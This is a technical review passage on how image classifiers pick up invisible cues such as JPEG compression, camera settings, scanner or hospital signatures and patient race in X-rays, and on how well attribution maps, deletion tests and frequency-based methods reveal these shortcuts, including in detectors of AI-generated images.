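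When the share was zero, a probe on the trained network identified the JPEG setting at close to chance level. As the share rose, the probe improved and the settings interfered more with recognition. The features also contained more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, none of which the researchers had linked to the classes. Apparently the networks became sensitive to fine pixel traces in general. Vision transformers behaved the same way, as did networks whose classes differed in resizing instead of compression.

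However, the lowest share at which the induced correlation clearly exceeded the natural one was about 20 per cent, several times the V of the original dataset. Training on the original ImageNet-1k produced features that contained more information about JPEG than those at a share of zero, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to the dataset's natural correlations. The difference may also arise partly because the networks at zero were trained on every class at all 22 settings and so learned to ignore the settings.

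For camera settings, they turned to LAION, a collection of web images with captions. About 40 million of the images in its revised version still have Exif data. A program sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, which took the place of classes. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. The researchers then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each:

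- The baseline subset was a random sample, with a V of 0.255.
- For the stronger subset they took, for each combination of camera settings, only images from its 40 most frequent topics. This raised V to 0.396.
- For the weaker subset they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

These values aren't comparable with those for ImageNet, because the categories are different. Networks trained on the stronger subset showed more interference from camera settings and recognised objects less well, while those trained on the weaker subset tended to show less interference and recognise objects better. The probe results were inconclusive, so a developer who had used only the probe would have missed a difference that the interference tests detected.

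### Training the traces away

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on networks trained on the original ImageNet-1k. The first was augmentation, altering the training images at random so that fragile cues stop being useful. They added random colour changes, blur and conversion to grey to the alterations already in the standard recipe. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Using all three reduced its sensitivity to both. Ramos and colleagues had suspected that augmentation has this effect after training a caption-based encoder with and without such alterations. They also noted an exception: SigLIP reveals less about JPEG than other caption-trained encoders, even though its training didn't use heavy augmentation.

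The second remedy works on an encoder that has already been trained. The researchers attach a linear layer to it and train a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. They then adjust the layer to make the classifier's predictions as close to uniform as possible. The adjustment also pushes apart the features of images with the same setting and keeps every feature close to its original value. The researchers alternate these two steps ten times, in a form of adversarial training.

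The table shows how the remedies affected a ResNet-50. The first two columns give linear-probe accuracy in per cent, and the third gives object-recognition accuracy. JPEG interference is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the arrangement that favours the correct class and the one that favours wrong classes. Camera interference is the corresponding difference between the two versions of the camera test.

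| Network | JPEG setting read | Manufacturer read | Objects recognised | JPEG interference | Camera interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Added augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Chance | 16.7 | 11.1 | – | – | – |

The adversarial layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but camera traces also became harder to read and less disruptive. The remedies lowered this network's accuracy by up to 1.7 points, although the adversarial layer preserved or slightly improved recognition in the large released encoders.

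Augmentation also raised accuracy on unusual test images, from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent on sketches and from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent on artistic renditions of objects. Stojnić and colleagues expected reduced reliance on file traces to help in such cases, but training on grey and recoloured pictures might improve accuracy on sketches even without that reduction.

### Race in chest X-rays

The best-known invisible cue in medical imaging indicates a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and at least 0.91 on X-rays from other hospitals. Radiologists generally consider the task impossible. No one knows what this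 cue looks like, unlike the tags that Sun and colleagues planted in chest X-rays.

The researchers tested several obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the list of diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build about 0.65. The networks also performed well on patients without any diagnosis. However, the paper's summary table lists an AUC of only 0.75 after training on data with equal disease distributions, which suggests a larger role for disease. Equalising the data may have left far fewer images to learn from, which could explain part of the drop.

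Next they filtered the X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images performed well until the images were visibly degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images performed well even after the filter had removed every recognisable structure and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

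*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, also reports tests on X-rays filtered to one narrow band of frequencies at a time. For White patients, each band alone gave an AUC between 0.75 and 0.87. Shrinking the X-rays to 4×4 pixels still left an AUC between 0.63 and 0.66.

The cue was just as hard to locate in the image. The researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares and trained networks on images with one square missing. The AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. Training on a single square gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for each square in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 in the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 in the bottom row. No single square is necessary, and most contain nearly enough information by themselves, which is the same redundancy that makes deletion tests misleading.

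The team also made Grad-CAM maps for X-rays, mammograms and other scans, and radiologists looked through them for a pattern. The radiologists found no body part that the maps consistently highlighted, and Gichoya and colleagues call the maps "non-contributory". The maps did not falsely implicate a feature such as the text marker in the corner, but they did not show what the cue was either. A correct map of a cue that is nearly everywhere in the image would look much like this, but a poor map of a cue with a definite location would too. Only the experiments with squares and filters favour the explanation that the cue is nearly everywhere.

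The researchers checked whether the highlighted areas mattered by blacking out a rectangle covering the highlighted part of each chest X-ray and running the original network again. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so the network could still find the cue outside the rectangle. To test whether the map had picked a particularly informative area, the researchers would also have needed to black out rectangles of the same size in random places, but the preprint's table compares the masked X-rays only with the unmasked ones.

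### Acquisition settings, scanners and hospitals

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that technical differences between hospitals explained their result, because networks trained on data from a single hospital or a single type of machine performed about as well. But staff in the same hospital can position patients or set up the machine differently. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that such factors matter. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises Lotter's study as showing that technical parameters, such as the view from which staff take the X-ray, contribute a great deal to race prediction.

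Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2023 study by Burns and others that predicted race from the greyscale histogram alone. A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness and discards their positions. If a network relied on the histogram, its prediction would not depend on where any pixel was, so even a perfect attribution map would not help someone looking for a highlighted organ.

Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including those from another institution. Race prediction was weaker and didn't carry over well between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race indirectly, from known confounders that differ between groups of patients.

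*AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical imaging, describes the same pattern in pneumonia and COVID-19 networks, which learned where an X-ray came from instead of signs of the disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks that could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and could partly predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Another network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

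The researchers then built test sets in which fractures were equally common across the other variables. With age, sex and other patient variables balanced, the fracture AUC fell to 0.67. With scanner, priority and other hospital variables balanced as well, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. This is much stronger evidence that the network relied on these variables than showing that the scanner can be identified from the image, because the network failed once the variables no longer predicted a fracture. The test required no pixel editing, but the variables had to be recorded first.

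Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in tissue slides from more than 3,000 cancer patients in a large public archive, reported in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*. Networks could identify the hospital that had submitted a slide, even after standard corrections for colour differences. Survival, tumour stage and mutations also varied between hospitals, so a network could appear to predict them by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues recommend keeping all slides from one hospital together, either in the training data or in the test data.

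To warn about shortcut learning, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knee anatomy doesn't show whether a person avoids these foods, and they traced the predictions to several confounding variables in the images. Preprocessing the X-rays was not enough to remove the shortcut.

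### Readable traces and used traces

All of these networks either predicted the cue after being trained to, or had features from which a probe could predict it. Neither finding proves that a diagnostic network relies on the cue. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect chest diseases and fitted a new final layer that predicted race, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.86. They concluded that networks are likely to pick up cues related to race and use them in their decisions. The new layer shows that the features contained information about race, but not that the original final layer, which made the diagnoses, gave that information any weight.

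Sutariya and Petersen repeated the experiment in 2026 and got a much lower AUC of 0.64. They used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient. The preprint describes a random split of the images but doesn't say whether each patient's images were kept together. If they weren't, the new layer could have recognised some patients instead of their race. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

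Sutariya and Petersen report that, as a control, Glocker and others probed a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Race could be predicted from its features about as well as from those of networks trained to diagnose a single disease. The ImageNet network was not trained to diagnose disease, so it could not have learned race as a diagnostic shortcut. A similar result for the diagnostic networks is therefore weak evidence that they learned one.

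Sutariya and Petersen also tried to make race harder to read. They masked everything outside the lungs, cropped the image to a box around the lungs, or evened out local contrast. On X-rays from a second hospital system, the results were:

| Preprocessing | Race AUC | Diagnosis AUC | Average gap in diagnosis AUC between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung mask | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
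| Lung crop | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

The mask made race hardest for a probe to detect but left the gap between groups unchanged. Evening out the contrast narrowed the gap slightly without changing how well the probe detected race. The gaps are small and reported without error margins, so these differences may be noise. Still, they don't support the idea that a network's results are more equal across groups when race is harder for a probe to detect. On the original hospital's X-rays, none of the three methods changed the race AUC much.

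The photograph experiments show the same separation inside a single network. Stojnić and colleagues probed a ResNet-50 at five successive stages. With normal training, file settings became easier to read up to the third stage and harder after that, as if the later stages discarded them. When the researchers tied JPEG settings strongly to the classes, the settings became easier to read through the final stage. A probe at the third stage would have found the settings in both networks, although only one had learned to depend on them.

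The training data don't settle the matter either. Another network learned only from images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. These settings couldn't help it tell the classes apart, but a probe still identified the JPEG setting of test images 29.9 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent by chance. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs. A network that learns to recognise textures may also become somewhat sensitive to compression without using it as a shortcut.

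A developer can find out whether a classifier relies on compression traces in a photograph by recompressing the file and running the classifier again. Nobody can make a second X-ray of the same patient that differs only in self-reported race, so researchers have to compare groups of patients. Earlier studies found that standard networks missed disease more often in Black patients. According to Sutariya and Petersen, such differences tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

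## Heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated images

An object classifier that relies on compression traces has learned the wrong thing, but a detector of AI-generated images is supposed to find faint traces in the pixels, because many generated images have no visible flaws. A heatmap for such a detector therefore has to distinguish faint traces left by the generator from those left by the file's history, such as compression.

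The two kinds of trace can look alike. Grommelt and colleagues summarise earlier research on how they arise. Older generators (generative adversarial networks, or GANs) enlarge small grids into full pictures, which leaves periodic patterns in the image's frequencies. Diffusion models leave other traces and can copy JPEG-like artifacts from their training photographs, as Stojnić and colleagues suspected of Stable Diffusion.

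The traces can also extend far beyond the generated content. When an editing program replaces part of a photograph, it often passes the whole picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, so pixels outside the edit change slightly too. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested detectors on such edits and then restored the original pixels outside the edited region. Detection fell towards chance, even though all the generated content was still there. A correct heatmap for these detectors would therefore have highlighted areas outside the edited region.

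Invisible watermarks could be another source of confusion, since some generators embed them in every image. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024), a ResNet-18 trained without the secret key quickly learned to detect the watermarks from every scheme tested except the paper's own. So a network can learn these patterns, but no published experiment appears to show that a detector of generated images relies on them.

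### Photographs in one format, generated images in another

Researchers have known about the format problem for several years. In 2024, Grommelt and colleagues examined the GenImage benchmark, which combines ImageNet photographs, mostly JPEG files at quality 96, with uncompressed images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images, detectors trained on GenImage increasingly classified them as photographs. Because compression might simply have destroyed the generators' traces, they also ran the test on the uncompressed photographs of faces described at the beginning.

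They then removed the differences in compression and image size from the training data. Average accuracy on images from generators that the detectors hadn't seen in training rose by more than 11 percentage points, for both a ResNet-50 and a transformer. The shortcut had helped the detectors only on familiar data.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, offer a way to measure such biases in finished detectors. Let C(x) be the detector's probability that image x is generated, and T(x) the same image after some change such as JPEG compression. The score shift is

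Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

The change in the detector's score after compression is averaged separately over photographs and generated images. If compression only destroys evidence, the detector becomes less certain about both classes. The scores of photographs rise towards 0.5, those of generated images fall towards 0.5, and the two averages roughly cancel. If they don't cancel, compression pushes images towards one class, and the detector counts as biased. The overall sensitivity is the absolute value of the sum of the two averages, averaged over all compression levels, and ranges from 0 to 2.

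To test the measure, they trained three small detectors on 800 photographs and 800 images from the generator FLUX. The first was trained with both classes at random JPEG qualities and had a sensitivity of 0.053. The second was trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed generated images. Its sensitivity was 1.059, and its outputs for both classes moved towards "photograph". The third was trained on uncompressed photographs and compressed generated images. Its sensitivity was 0.876, and its outputs for both classes moved towards "generated". An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all test images equally and records accuracy, gave similar results for the second and third detectors even though they erred in opposite directions.

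The table gives their results for six published detectors, averaged over JPEG qualities from 100 to 10. The original photographs were uncompressed.

| Detector | Shift for photographs | Shift for generated images | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
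| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE behaves almost exactly like the small detector trained on compressed photographs. Since a probability can't fall below zero, its average score for the uncompressed photographs must have been at least 0.547, so it tended to classify them as generated. Compression corrected this and raised AIDE's accuracy. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that AIDE handles JPEG compression well.

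Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE is sensitive to JPEG compression because it uses high frequencies, which JPEG removes. The training data may be a better explanation. AIDE was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. In GenImage, which combines the same two sources, the photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are lossless files. Both explanations could be true, because a detector that uses high frequencies can easily learn to separate real from generated images by their compression.

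RINE's two averages nearly cancel, yet its sensitivity is 0.150, so compression must push its scores towards "generated" at some quality levels and towards "photograph" at others. The detectors ranked differently under other image changes. WebP compression affected DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did, enlarging an image raised the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI, and rotation affected all six detectors. B-Free, which was trained on closely matched photographs and generated images, was the steadiest under JPEG, though less steady on a second pair of datasets.

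The sum can be misleading for a detector that detects a generator's traces and labels everything else a photograph. Compression would erase the traces and lower the scores of generated images, but the scores of photographs wouldn't change. The averages wouldn't cancel, so the detector would look biased even if its training data had been perfectly matched. A shift in the scores of photographs is better evidence of a format shortcut, as in Grommelt and colleagues' test on face photographs.

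### A repair that moved the shortcut

If an online marketplace rejects a customer's photograph as AI-generated, it may have to justify the decision. *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a preprint by Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, examines whether a heatmap could serve as evidence. They collected 169,751 photographs from product reviews and made 16,776 imitations with ten image generators. No product appeared in both the training and the test images.

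The detector had a frozen general-purpose encoder (PE-Core), 44 hand-designed measurements of fine detail and noise, and a small classifier on top. Its area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) was 0.9999, where 1 means that every generated image ranks above every photograph. Guessing would give about 0.09 because generated images were rare.

Kuturin and colleagues treated this score as a warning. The photographs were WebP files and the generated images were JPEGs, so they converted the generated test images to WebP and ran the detector again. The PR-AUC fell to 0.7254. To check that the conversion hadn't destroyed the evidence that the images were generated, they gave the converted images to five public detectors, whose scores changed by at most 0.07. These detectors are a weak control because they had scored only between 0.10 and 0.30 before the conversion. A version of the researchers'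 own detector with a different encoder, DINOv3, is a more convincing control. Its score fell by only 0.032, so the converted images probably still contained plenty of evidence.

The researchers tried to fix this by converting the generated training images to WebP as well. The retrained detector reached 0.9976 on test images that had gone through the same conversion. But when they checked a few dozen files by hand, it labelled everything from their own converter as generated, including real photographs, and missed most of the generated images in their original format. Across all the original test files, it caught only 24.7 per cent of the generated images, and the median probability it gave generated images was 0.0004. The photographs in the training data had only been through the marketplace's encoder, so the detector had learned to detect the researchers' converter instead of the difference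 between WebP and JPEG.

For the second repair, they gave both classes the same final processing, resizing each image to 1,200 pixels on its longer side and saving it as WebP at quality 80. They also dropped the 44 measurements. To find out which change had helped, they trained a model with each of the four combinations, from three random starts each. The table shows the average PR-AUC on the original test files.

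| Training data | With the 44 measurements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Only generated images converted | 0.680 | 0.716 |
| Same final encoding for both classes | 0.892 | 0.857 |

The common encoding raised the score by 0.176 on average, with a standard error of 0.009. Dropping the measurements made no difference on average. Kuturin and colleagues had expected the encoder to pick up almost nothing about compression, but the detector without the measurements still did badly after the one-sided conversion. The encoder must have passed on enough of the converter's traces for the classifier to learn them. Similarly, the encoders that Ramos and colleagues probed revealed JPEG settings.

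The test behind this table uses the original files, in which format still reveals the class. The first detector scored 0.9999 on these files by exploiting format, so a high score here can't prove that the repaired detector doesn't rely on it. For a better test, the researchers gave each of 1,500 photographs and 1,500 generated images one of eight encoding histories, regardless of class. The repaired detector scored 0.9769, practically the same as on the original versions of these files (0.9752), while the detector from the first repair scored 0.8459.

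The repaired detector still responds to compression. Changing only the encoding history moved 33 per cent of all images, and 59.1 per cent of the generated ones, across its decision threshold at least once. The common final step also doesn't erase all traces of earlier steps, since the 44 measurements alone could still partly separate the two classes, with a PR-AUC of 0.7145 compared with 0.254 for guessing. The repaired detector barely used this information, since adding the measurements to the encoder's features improved its score by only 0.0009.

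Using JPEG for the final step would have created a new cue. The generated images already had an 8×8 JPEG grid, and a second JPEG pass would have aligned with it, while the marketplace's WebP conversion had removed any such grid from the photographs. The researchers wrote a version that first shifts each image by a random 0 to 7 pixels to break this alignment, but they didn't run it.

The researchers found the original shortcut and its replacement without help from heatmaps. They found them because a score looked too good, they knew the file formats, and they could convert the files and rerun the detector.

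### The deletion test against control maps

Kuturin and colleagues then asked whether any attribution map describes what moves the detector's score. They rank the regions of an image by a map's scores, blur them in that order, and record how far the logit falls:

D = (1/K) × Σ [z(x) − z(xₖ)]

Here xₖ is the image after step k, K is the number of steps, and z is the logit for "generated". The study also normalises the drop using the score of the completely blurred image. It compares each map with a random map, because blurring anything may lower the score. A map passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average advantage over the random map is entirely above zero. Two other control maps, a blob in the centre and an edge filter, are also independent of the detector.

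The researchers first tested maps for the detector from the first repair, using photographs in which an editing tool had inserted or replaced something. The detector classified 96 of 100 edited images as real, and no map beat the random one. The maps had little to explain because the detector's output stayed so firmly at "real". On 60 fully generated images, two of thirteen maps passed, about as many as chance would produce over the two sets of images.

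They repeated the test with the repaired detector on 200 edited images and the 60 generated ones. Of the 17 maps, 12 passed on the edited images and 8 on the generated ones. Two of the 17 were the centre and edge controls, so 12 of the 15 real methods passed on edited images. The three that failed were all variants of Grad-CAM, and none of them had an advantage on generated images either.

The table shows some of the maps. The last column gives pixel average precision, which is high when a map scores the pixels inside the edited region above the rest.

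| Map | Advantage, edited images | Advantage, generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Centre blob | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge filter | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | +0.059 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.180 |
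| Pooling decomposition | +0.045 | +0.052 | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |

On edited images, the advantage of the centre blob, the edge filter and Grad-CAM is not clearly different from zero. On generated images, the centre blob and Grad-CAM did clearly worse than the random map. Kuturin and colleagues built the region ensemble and the pooling decomposition themselves. The ensemble combines three maps and assigns scores to small connected regions of similar pixels, and the decomposition divides the score among the patches that the encoder pools into its final features.

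Perturbation methods scored highest on both sets. RISE came first on edited images (+0.177), just ahead of occlusion, and second on generated images (+0.106). However, the test favors these methods, because occlusion makes its map by blurring patches and the test checks the map the same way. Blurring can also add a cue of its own, as it did with the simple detector of fine detail.

To see how much the fill matters, the researchers repeated the test on the first repair's detector, filling the deleted regions with the average colour instead of a blur. The average advantage of the region ensemble changed from −0.835 to +1.798, and two related methods also switched from negative to positive. None of these values was clearly different from zero, and a few images dominated the averages. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the measurement was unstable than that one fill favours these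 methods. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on the repaired detector, so its results depend on blur alone.

A map can also pass the deletion test without being able to reveal the shortcut. Attention rollout, which came third on both sets of images, multiplies the encoder's attention weights across its layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final features. It doesn't use the classifier on top, which is the only part the researchers trained. Both detectors use the same frozen encoder, so attention rollout produces the same map for any given picture before and after the repair, although one detector recognises the researchers' converter and the other mostly doesn't.

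A map that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong either. When evidence is spread evenly over the frame, like the watermark in the worked example, blurring any patch has about the same effect, so even a perfect map can't beat a random one. The maps' advantages over random ones were mostly smaller on fully generated images than on edited ones. This is consistent with evidence being spread more evenly in fully generated images, but the two sets of images also differ in other ways.

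In a separate run on 184 images, slight noise in the input almost completely changed how Integrated Gradients and two Grad-CAM variants ranked the pixels. The noise may also have damaged the faint traces that the detector relies on, so this instability is weaker evidence against the maps than it would normally be.

### Why overlap with the edit gives a different ranking

The researchers knew which region each editing tool was meant to change, so they could also check whether the maps highlighted it. The centre blob scored almost as well as the best real method (0.462 against 0.466), although it uses no information from the detector and failed the deletion test. Occlusion, which did very well in the deletion test, scored only 0.256. The pooling decomposition passed the deletion test on both sets but overlapped with the edits less than a random map did.

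This is partly because people's large edits nearly always include the centre of the picture. The centre blob therefore scored 0.925 on the eight largest edits but only 0.290 on small ones, where the region ensemble scored slightly higher, at 0.336.

The outlines also don't reliably show what changed. For edits made with OpenAI's gpt-image-2, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the region the tool was supposed to edit. The medians for the other two tools were 1.14 per cent for FLUX and 0.19 per cent for Bria. A map that correctly marked gpt-image-2's traces outside the outline would score lower for doing so.

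The two tests also differ in that overlap measures whether a map finds the edit, while the deletion test measures whether it finds what changes the detector's score. These are the same only if the detector bases its score on the edit. The repaired detector missed 125 of the 200 edits, and counting every miss as zero lowered the region ensemble's overlap from 0.466 to 0.200. Even when a detector responds to an edited picture, it may be responding to faint changes that the editing program made elsewhere in the picture.

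A software error affected the overlap scores in an earlier version of the evaluation. The program stretched the maps over the whole photograph, although the detector processes only a square from the middle. Correcting this raised the region ensemble's overlap on the first repair's detector from 0.398 to 0.489. Another standard method, which combines attention with gradients, returned an empty map for every image because of how the encoder's software computes attention. Without a check for empty maps, someone could have concluded that the detector had found nothing.

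Kuturin and colleagues propose showing users the region ensemble to locate edits, and they explicitly don't claim that it explains the decision. Their work is one preprint about photographs from one marketplace. They tested the maps on only 60 fully generated images and ran no human study, so their work doesn't show whether a moderator would decide better with a map. Their main results about maps also need to be confirmed on a detector trained end to end, where the encoder itself could learn the task.

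### Attribution strength as a measure of realism

A more favourable result comes from a study that ignores where the colour falls. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, use attribution scores to rate image generators. For each generator, they train a separate classifier to distinguish its images from photographs. They then compute Integrated Gradients for a set of test images, take the median absolute score over the pixels of each image, and average these medians. After rescaling, this gives the generator's attribution strength s. They combine it with the classifier's accuracy a:

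score = a + a¹⁰⁰ × (1 − s)

A high score is supposed to mean that the generator's images are easy to recognise as artificial. The researchers compared the score with the human error rate, the share of images that people had misjudged in an earlier study. If the score works, the correlation should be close to −1. The table also shows the Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 features, a common measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of photographs.

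| Images | Generators | New score | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of objects) | 13 | −0.77 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 9 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 7 | −0.96 | −0.93 |

The new score is clearly better for faces and slightly better for bedrooms, but the established measure is better for the other two datasets. Each dataset has 7 to 13 generators, so a few unusual ones can change a correlation considerably.

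The maps also contribute less to the score than its description suggests. If a classifier is 99 per cent accurate, a¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. At 95 per cent it is below 0.01, and the score is almost the same as the accuracy. The ImageNet classifiers were right about 93 per cent of the time on average, so the maps could matter only for generators whose classifier did much better than that. The maps still have some effect on the ImageNet results, since replacing the median with other summaries changed the correlation, in one case to −0.45. Comparing the score with accuracy alone would show how much the maps add.

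Ristori and colleagues also plotted attribution strength on its own against human error. For classifiers that recognised little beyond their own generator's images, attribution was stronger when people found it harder to tell that those images were AI-generated. Ristori and colleagues believe that the maps pick up irregular textures and structures of the kind that people notice. But that explanation seems to predict the opposite relation, with stronger attribution for images that people identify more easily.

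A high median can also mean that the evidence is spread over the whole frame, where one would expect faint traces that people can't see. For example, if a map of 100 pixels has a total score of 100, the median is 1 when every pixel scores 1, but 0 when ten pixels score 10 each and the rest score 0. Spread probably isn't the whole explanation, since using the mean instead of the median gave similar correlations on CIFAR-10 and faces and only a somewhat weaker one on bedrooms.

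The study reports no test with matched file formats, but one result suggests that the face classifiers did not simply use file format to tell generated images from photographs. They recognised 99.49 per cent of the images from their own generator but only 0.03 per cent of those from other generators. If they had relied on format alone, they would have caught the other generators' images too. Each generator's images may still have been through their own sequence of resizing and saving, which a classifier could learn along with the generator's own traces.

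As with the marketplace photographs, maps from Grad-CAM and related methods didn't give reliable correlations, and the results depended on the network. The maps were apparently unreliable because they are coarse and tend to highlight the centre of the picture whatever the generator. They worked better on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32×32 pixels. Correlations were weaker with vision transformers than with convolutional classifiers.

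The study therefore supports using the overall strength of an attribution map as a rough statistic about a generator, at least with convolutional classifiers. Because the score discards the positions of the coloured regions, the study doesn't support inferring a cause from those regions in a single image. Retraining the classifiers on images with the same encoding history in both classes could show how much of the attribution strength comes from the generators and how much from the files' encoding.

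## Ways to find invisible cues beyond pixel maps

Ristori and colleagues could rate image generators without using the location of the attribution. Other methods don't rely on position either. Some describe a cue by its frequency or by a pattern in the network's internal features, and others change the image or check the records that came with it. These methods differ mainly in how much a developer has to know beforehand.

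### Frequencies instead of pixels

An image of N pixels is also a sum of N fixed patterns, each multiplied by its own amplitude:

x = Σₖ yₖvₖ

In the Fourier and cosine transforms, the patterns vₖ are waves. Each has length 1, meaning the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. Any two are perpendicular, meaning the products of their corresponding pixel values add up to zero. The amplitude of a pattern is then yₖ = Σᵢ vₖᵢxᵢ.

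If yₖ rises slightly, each pixel i changes by vₖᵢ times as much. The gradient with respect to the amplitude is therefore Σᵢ vₖᵢ ∂z/∂xᵢ, and gradient times input becomes

Sₖ = yₖ × Σᵢ vₖᵢ ∂z/∂xᵢ

Since Σₖ yₖvₖᵢ = xᵢ, these scores add up over all k to Σᵢ xᵢ ∂z/∂xᵢ, the same total as on the pixel map. The network stays the same, but the total is divided among the coefficients yₖ instead of the pixels.

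This can make a large difference for a faint, regular watermark. The earlier watermark detector had a pixel map that looked like noise, but its +1s and −1s could be arranged as a checkerboard instead of at random. A checkerboard is the Fourier wave that alternates fastest in both directions. Scaled to length 1, it has the values +1/224 and −1/224, so the watermark has an amplitude of 50,176 / 224 = 224. The noise still has a standard deviation of 5, because switching from pixels to another set of perpendicular patterns doesn't change its spread. The watermark is therefore about 45 times the noise at this frequency, compared with a fifth of the noise at any one pixel. No other frequency affects the detector's output, so the map has a single coloured point with a score of about 50,176. Even on an unmarked image, the gradient is zero everywhere except at that point.

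The Fourier transform does not make the random arrangement stand out from the noise. The arrangement's amplitude is about 1 at every frequency, and the noise is still 5. The arrangement would reduce to a single amplitude only in a set of patterns that contains the watermark itself, and building that set requires already having the watermark.

Compression is an intermediate case. In the earlier picture with an edge down the middle, the edge affects only the 224 cosine waves that don't vary from top to bottom, while the grain affects all 50,176. So for the crude detector of fine detail, about half of the attribution on the original picture falls on waves unrelated to the edge. On the compressed picture, those waves score zero because the grain is gone. Comparing the frequency maps of the two pictures shows this change, but the compressed picture's frequency map alone is no more helpful than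 its pixel map. The comb of JPEG amplitudes is even harder to find, because a score for each amplitude doesn't show their spacing.

### Tests on sound, heartbeats and photographs

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, place two extra layers in front of a finished network. One converts the signal into frequencies and the other converts it back, so the output doesn't change, but an attribution method can stop at the frequencies in between. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the extra step is

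Rₖ = Σₙ (cₖₙ / xₙ) Rₙ

where Rₙ is the relevance of sample n, xₙ is its value, and cₖₙ is the part of that value that comes from wave k. These parts add up to xₙ, so the total relevance stays the same here too. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that Integrated Gradients computed on frequencies is equivalent to adding such a layer.

In one test, a network had to identify which of four frequencies were present in an artificial signal. The relevance was spread fairly evenly along the time axis, but along the frequency axis, 94 per cent of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, or 80 per cent when the signal was noisier. With the plain gradient, the figures were 51 and 46 per cent.

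Vielhaben and colleagues then added noise only to the zeros in a set of spoken-digit recordings. The network learned this shortcut and classified 98 per cent of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever digit the speaker had said. On the time axis, its map differed visibly from that of a normal network only in the silence before and after the digit. On the frequency axis, the relevance lay below 50 Hz. The fundamental frequency of men's voices starts at about 85 Hz, so someone who knew this could have noticed the problem without suspecting noise.

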